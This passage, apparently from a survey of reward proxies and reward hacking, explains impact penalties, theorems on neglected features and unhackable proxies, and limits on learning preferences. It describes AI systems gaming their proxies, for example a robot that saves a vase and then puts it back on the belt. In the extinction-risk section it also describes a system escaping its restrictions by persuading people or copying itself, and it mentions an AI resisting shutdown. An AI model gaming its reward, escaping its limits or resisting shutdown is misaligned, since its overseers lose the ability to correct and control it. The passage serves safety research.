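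Another loophole depends on what the penalty compares the world with. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as an impact for as long as it lasts. The robot may save the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. Comparing the world with its starting state would be worse, because the robot would be penalized even for the movement of a clock's hands.

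AUP also measures what the robot can do, which is an imperfect stand-in for what people care about. For example, reading someone's private letters may leave all the robot's auxiliary values unchanged, while curing a disease might change them a great deal. All these experiments also used small grids, so they provide little evidence about how well a system could learn the auxiliary values in a real factory.

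### What designers have to supply

| Rule | What designers must supply | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A prior that includes something close to the true reward | The robot is confident about the wrong goals, or too cautious to be useful |
| DivDis | New examples in which the features come apart, and a few labels | No head learns what people meant |
| Quantiliser | Safe ordinary behaviour, with an estimate of its average harm | The system makes existing harm more common |
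| KL penalty | A good starting system, and a reason to think errors are light-tailed | Rare, enormous errors raise the score |
| Correlation penalty | Ordinary behaviour, and the correlation r on it | The penalty is too weak to prevent a loss |
| Early stopping | The largest plausible angle θ | The system stops too late, or gives up value for nothing |
| AUP | A safe way to do nothing, a value for λ and how far ahead to look | Delayed harms escape the penalty, or the system does nothing |

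Testers can measure some of these. They can estimate r by having people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour. The angle θ is closely related to the STARC distance, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate it from a limited number of expert judgements. The angle is harder to estimate than r because it covers every possible policy, including ones nobody has tried.

A prior is harder still to check. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method treats as known the designer's proxy, the proxies she could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. Engineers can write these down because they are facts about the design process. The prior probability that Alice hates lava is not such a fact, yet in the lava example it alone determines the robot's belief about this.

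Doing nothing is usually a safe baseline for a factory robot, but a car that stops steering on a motorway will crash within seconds. Its designers would do better to use the behaviour of good drivers as the baseline. A hospital with thousands of records from careful surgeons can do the same with those records. A robot exploring unfamiliar ground has no such examples, but an engineer may be able to tell it by radio to avoid hazards such as lava.

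## Why no test works for every proxy

Several mathematical results show that no single test can permanently approve a proxy for every system and every setting. Each result rests on assumptions, and a tester who knows them can work out whether the result applies to a particular proxy.

### What the proxy leaves out

Most proxies count only some of the things people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens to the rest. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. The features draw on shared resources, so nobody can have a lot of everything, and each has a lowest possible value. The proxy counts some of the features and rises whenever one of them does. A system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

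Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table shows one course the system might take, with invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each feature.

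| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first because revenue and engagement start low, but it ends with no diversity or well-being. If any well-being remained, the system could raise its score by lowering well-being and using the freed attention to increase revenue, so it would not yet have maximised the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this argument to prove that if the system settles in a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum.

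That need not be a disaster, since people might care very little about the missing features. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that at least one neglected feature can fall far enough. The second, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Compactness holds, for example, if the resources used and the benefits add up across features, the resources needed per unit increase in a feature never get close to zero, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

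Under these conditions, a system that maximises the proxy will eventually push the world below any level of value, however low. This is true of every proxy that leaves out at least one feature, whichever method the system uses to raise the proxy.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth accepts that neglected features end at their minimum but argues that Compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when this does harm. In his example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best combination has both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness.

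Suppose people start with 3 of each. The system can first use up the spare resources, but after that it can raise happiness only by giving up beauty.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Further trading | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy maximised | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

People end up 1.75 worse off. But if they start with 2 of each, maximising the same proxy raises the value from 4 to 4.25, so they end up slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to explain why only the first goes wrong.

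This example is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough. If beauty could drop to −10, the system would end with a value of about −5.7, which is worse than either starting point. With a minimum of 0, beauty cannot fall far enough to harm people who started with little.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Suppose the true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every combination of happiness and beauty in the same order as x + y. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, maximising happiness still makes people worse off, lowering the value from 0.998 to 0.986. Yet Compactness fails, because every state is worth more than 0, however negative happiness and beauty become.

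Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. A system that maximises the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance compares outcomes with the present instead. It holds if some neglected feature is now above its minimum and losing it would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in exchange. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes people worse off than if the system had done nothing.

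Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points. Without beauty, people can have at most 4.25. The condition therefore holds for people who start with 3 of each, because 4.25 is less than 6, and fails for people who start with 2 of each, because 4.25 is more than 4.

Some proxies satisfy neither condition but are still harmless to maximise. Neth describes a case in which x + y can be at most 5 and the true value is x + 2y. A proxy that counts only y leaves out x, which people also want. But y is worth twice as much as x for the same resources, so maximising the proxy puts everything into y and gives the highest possible true value, 10.

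Actual Balance also gives testers a question to ask people. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. A tester could ask whether any number of papers with no significance at all could make the department's research better than it is today. If people say no, the department should not maximise that count. This question is more useful than asking whether the proxy leaves anything out, since nearly every proxy does. But the answer still depends on people's judgement of a situation they have never seen, and Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is used to predict.

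None of these results shows how soon the harm will arrive. A department might improve for twenty years before the trade-offs turn bad, or it might get worse in the first month. The results also assume that the system controls everything that affects the neglected features. If outside pressure, such as journals that reject insignificant papers, keeps significance up, the system may never drive it to its minimum.

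### Changing the proxy or stopping

If designers could stop the system from changing the neglected features, raising the proxy would be safe. In the happiness example, holding beauty at 3 would let the system raise the value to at most 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this remedy but note that it is hard to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed.

They also suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, designers estimate how much value people would gain if slightly more of the shared resources went into each feature. The designers then build a proxy from the features with the largest and smallest gains, and hold all the others constant. On the recommendation platform, the scarcest feature always has the largest gain.

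| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Using four simple proxies in turn leads to the best possible state, although maximising any one of them forever without protecting the other features would have done harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method works in general if Compactness holds and returns diminish smoothly.

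Neth objects that the method requires information designers don't have. They would have to measure all four features, including well-being, which they left out of the original proxy because it was hard to measure. They would also have to know how the true value responds to each feature to tell which one would raise it most. Designers with this information would hardly need a proxy. Neth agrees, however, that changing proxies over time can sometimes help, as can using several at once if they don't all omit the same feature.

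Another version lets the neglected features change but has people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each stage improves things if the proxy contains the features with the most to gain, the system wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for people to react. The assumption about waste is essential because a wasteful system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and people can only guard against that in the worst case by switching it off immediately.

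Neth's own suggestion, which requires less information, is for designers to optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. In the happiness example, they would stop soon after the spare resources ran out, with a value near 6.58. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule follows the same idea.

This seems a sensible policy for a government or a school, but Neth points out several ways it could fail:

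- People may not notice the decline, especially if it affects something they can't measure.
- The harm may come late. A school that neglects reading for pleasure might not see the result for ten years.
- Something else may have caused the decline. If a flood hits a town just after it adopts a new target, the town may abandon a good policy.
- An AI system may resist being switched off.

He thinks the last problem is easier to manage than building an ideal proxy for every situation. The method also guarantees very little, because things may get worse as soon as the system starts.

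Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some measure of value, even if they never write it down. Neth argues that this doesn't remove the need for a proxy, because the rules don't determine what a system values, so an AI could obey all of them and still kill everyone.

### A robot that tosses a coin

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that features compete for resources. Skalse and colleagues proved a result about unhackable proxies that doesn't need this assumption. An unhackable proxy never ranks two policies in strictly the opposite order from the true reward.

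The household robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom seemed to have such a proxy. Its owner values all three rooms equally, and the proxy never scores one fixed list of rooms above another that the owner prefers. But the robot might also be able to toss a weighted coin each morning, then clean the whole house on heads and nothing on tails.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average value to owner |
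|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen every day | 1 | 2 |
| Whole house on 60% of days, nothing on the others | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The coin-tossing policy now has a higher proxy score than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner likes it less. The same thing happens for any chance of heads between a half and two thirds. The two policies have the same proxy score when the chance is a half, and the same value to the owner when it is two thirds.

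The general proof assumes that a proxy and a true reward never strictly disagree. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions can match the score of any other policy. For each policy, one mixture matches its proxy score and one matches its true reward. If the proportions of those mixtures differ, the proxy and the true reward disagree about whether the policy is better than any mixture between them. The proportions must therefore be the same for every policy, which means the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a constant reward, which gives every policy the same score and is useless as a proxy.

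The argument assumes that the robot can toss its coin once and stick to the result. Some systems instead choose again at every step, based only on their current situation. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the theorem to these systems. The theorem also holds if the tester considers only policies whose proxy scores are within a small margin of the highest, so the tester can't avoid the problem by ignoring badly trained systems.

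The theorem doesn't apply if the tester limits the system to a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every such list with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by requiring that the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. Two policies always lie on one line, and if people prefer one of them, a proxy that isn't constant must either agree with that preference or reverse it.

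A proxy that is unhackable on a finite list can become hackable if the owner's values differ from what the tester assumed. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room. The proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, while the proxy still scores the two rooms higher. The tester therefore has to know the owner's values fairly well to be sure that the proxy is safe.

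The theorem proves that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It doesn't show that training will find them or that the mistake is large. In the coin example, the owner loses an average of a fifth of a room per day. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts harmless disagreements. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy score and a high true value, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that designers should validate a system trained on a learned reward before using it.

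A weaker standard, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison with ordinary behaviour, can also allow a guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a reward function corrected by its method never leaves people worse off than ordinary behaviour does. The corrected function may still rank some policies wrongly.

### Why watching people is not enough

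So far, the true reward has been fixed but unknown to the system. A tester also has to find out what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that people's behaviour alone is not enough to identify it when nobody knows how rational they are.

Any explanation of why the person in the earlier example watches videos until two every morning includes both what they want and how they turn wants into actions.

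| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Videos more than sleep | Does what they want |
| Sleep more than videos | Gives in to temptation late at night |
| As few videos as possible | Always does what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit |

All four explanations fit the person's behaviour. Watching the person for another year won't show which one is right, because the second part of each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever the person does. Even the third explanation, which sounds absurd, is consistent with the recorded behaviour. A system built on the first explanation would recommend more videos, while one built on the second might turn off the screen at midnight.

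Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem either. Adding "and that is exactly what they want" to a complete description of how a person behaves makes it hardly any longer. The correct explanation has to separate the person's wants from their habits and weaknesses, so there is no reason to expect it to be shorter. A preference for simple explanations therefore cannot rule out the idea that every mistake people make is deliberate.

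A person's answers about their regrets are also behaviour, so they are evidence of what the person wants only if the tester assumes that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. Most people would accept this assumption, at least for calm answers to clear questions. But the theorem shows that a system cannot learn it from behaviour alone, so a designer has to build it in.

People understand one another despite this limit because they share many assumptions about what people are like. For example, they assume that a person who screams after touching a stove dislikes the pain. A designer can give a system similar assumptions, and Lang and Forré have designers specify what an evaluator believes. The limit is a reason to write such assumptions down and check what happens if they are wrong, but it doesn't show that nobody can learn what people want.

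### Mistakes in one case out of a thousand

Even with good assumptions, a tester may miss an error that matters only in rare situations. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how much human feedback a system would need to find such an error.

The calculation compares two theories of what people want, which differ only in a share α of all cases. Outside those cases, people's answers are no help in choosing between the theories. Within them, each answer points to the correct theory with probability 1/2 + ε, so ε measures how far the answers lean from even. Acting on the wrong theory costs people an average value of γ. If a perfect detector can identify the rare cases, the system can reduce the expected loss to η after looking through an average of at most

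(1/(2αε²)) × log(γ/η)

cases. Suppose the two theories differ in 0.1% of cases, so α is 0.001, and the answers lean by 0.1, so people point to the correct theory 60% of the time. To make the loss a tenth of γ, the system has to look through about 115,000 cases.

This figure is easy to misread. It counts the cases the system looks through while waiting for rare ones to turn up, and only about 115 of them lead to a question. It is also an amount that suffices, so a better method might need fewer cases. Another of Gaikwad's formulas gives a minimum for a system without a detector. After n questions, the loss in the worse of the two situations is at least

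(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

With ε at 0.1, κ is about 0.081, so no method can guarantee the same tenfold reduction with fewer than about 11,300 questions. A perfect detector cuts that number to about 115, although the system has to look through many more cases to find those 115.

These formulas fail if Gaikwad's definitions are taken literally. Under those definitions, people favour the truly better action 60% of the time if the first theory is correct and 40% of the time if the second is. But the better action also depends on the theory. If it is action 1 under the first theory and action 2 under the second, people choose action 1 in 60% of their answers under both theories, so no number of questions could tell the theories apart. The formulas work if people choose action 1 in 60% of their answers under the first theory and 40% under the second, as the proof requires.

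If evaluators consistently misjudge rare cases, such as a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball, collecting more answers from the same evaluators won't correct the error. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating feedback as a channel that carries limited information. If that limit is fixed and the possible values differ enough from one another, some error remains no matter how large the dataset is.

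The numbers depend strongly on the assumptions. Halving α doubles the number of cases the system has to look through, and halving ε quadruples it. The model also assumes that cases arrive at random, but a tester who can construct rare cases, or generate them with a program as ReQueST does, needn't wait for them. Gaikwad also suggests training two preference models on different information and looking where they disagree. Such a detector will miss some rare cases, and if it catches only half of them, the system has to look through twice as many cases. The working paper describes simulations that could check the formulas but reports no results from them.

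### Failures too large for a simple model

Mathematical proofs and small simulations can reveal only the failures that their models can represent. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that pursuing almost any stated goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. They don't take a position on whether the hypothesis is true. They ask what a model would have to contain to be useful for judging the usual argument for it.

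That argument has four steps. Attempts to write down human values will be imperfect, because nobody can define ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" in exact physical terms. A system with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. People depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption would kill them. Finally, restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful system. If its designers draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside, it might persuade a person to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk or find a way out that nobody had considered.

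For each step, a model needs a matching feature.

| What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The things people care about are not basic parts of the model | A game with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
| The system can change or take apart almost anything | An online meeting space full of furniture that does nothing |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a boat crash |
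| The system has some way around its restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

The model should also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and experts should be able to work out the best strategy for each goal. The last requirement conflicts with the others. Nobody can mathematically solve the real world, which has every feature in the table. Experts can solve a small gridworld, but it lacks almost everything the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all the necessary features would be too complex to analyse.

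They compare this to an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A diagram with a stationary Moon can't settle the argument, however detailed it is. Similarly, a proxy that causes no disaster in a gridworld without people has not been tested for disasters.

This doesn't make extinction any more likely. If nobody could have produced a proof of danger, the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, and it leaves open how much would be enough to cause a disaster and whether any real system could reach that point. Kovarik and colleagues think researchers may still be able to study parts of the argument separately in manageable models. Experiments with increasingly powerful systems would be more realistic, but they could be dangerous if the hypothesis is true.

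*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in an abstract model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophic loss of value unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The theorem supports the idea that a short list of goals is not enough for an extremely capable system. It does not establish that the real world is similar enough to the model for the same thing to happen.

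### Guarantees for one task

Results like these show only that no guarantee covers every proxy, every possible behaviour and every level of optimisation pressure. They don't prove that testing proxies is pointless, though people sometimes read them that way. The designer of one system needs a much narrower guarantee, and several theorems offer one to a designer who accepts limits.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful result for systems whose capabilities are limited enough. However little information designers can convey, some proxy allows such a system to do better than the present level. The theorem requires that the policies that seem equally good without any information from people differ in how good they actually are.

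In the example of happiness and beauty, if people start with 3 units of each and a limit stops the system from raising happiness above 4, the system can't leave them worse off than they started, provided it doesn't waste resources. At the limit, they have 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a value of 6, the same as before. A limit of 3.58 would be better still. To set the limit, a designer needs to know roughly where people started and how the two features trade off, but doesn't need a proxy that counts beauty.

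Designers can also limit how far a system moves from behaviour they have already checked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that if the proxy's error has a known upper bound at each distance from the starting policy, limiting the distance also limits how much the proxy can overstate improvements. Suppose the proxy overstates improvements by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance, and the system can move at most 5 units. The overstatement is then at most 0.5, so if the proxy has gained 2 points, people have gained at least 1.5. The bound is hard to find because it has to hold for every policy at each distance, so measuring the errors of a few isn't enough.

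For some kinds of optimisation, a tester who sees the true reward rise and then fall can also conclude that further optimisation won't raise it again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers methods with a single setting that controls how strongly they favour high proxy scores. If the true reward is bounded and raising the setting always shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores, the average true reward changes direction at most once. Best-of-n sampling meets the second condition, with the number of answers generated, n, as the setting.

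A tester who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to check for a higher one further on. But the measurements must be accurate enough to distinguish a real fall from noise, and the result applies only while the language model and the proxy stay the same. A tester could not have used it to predict the sudden failures in the traffic simulation, because Pan and colleagues trained a new, more capable network each time.
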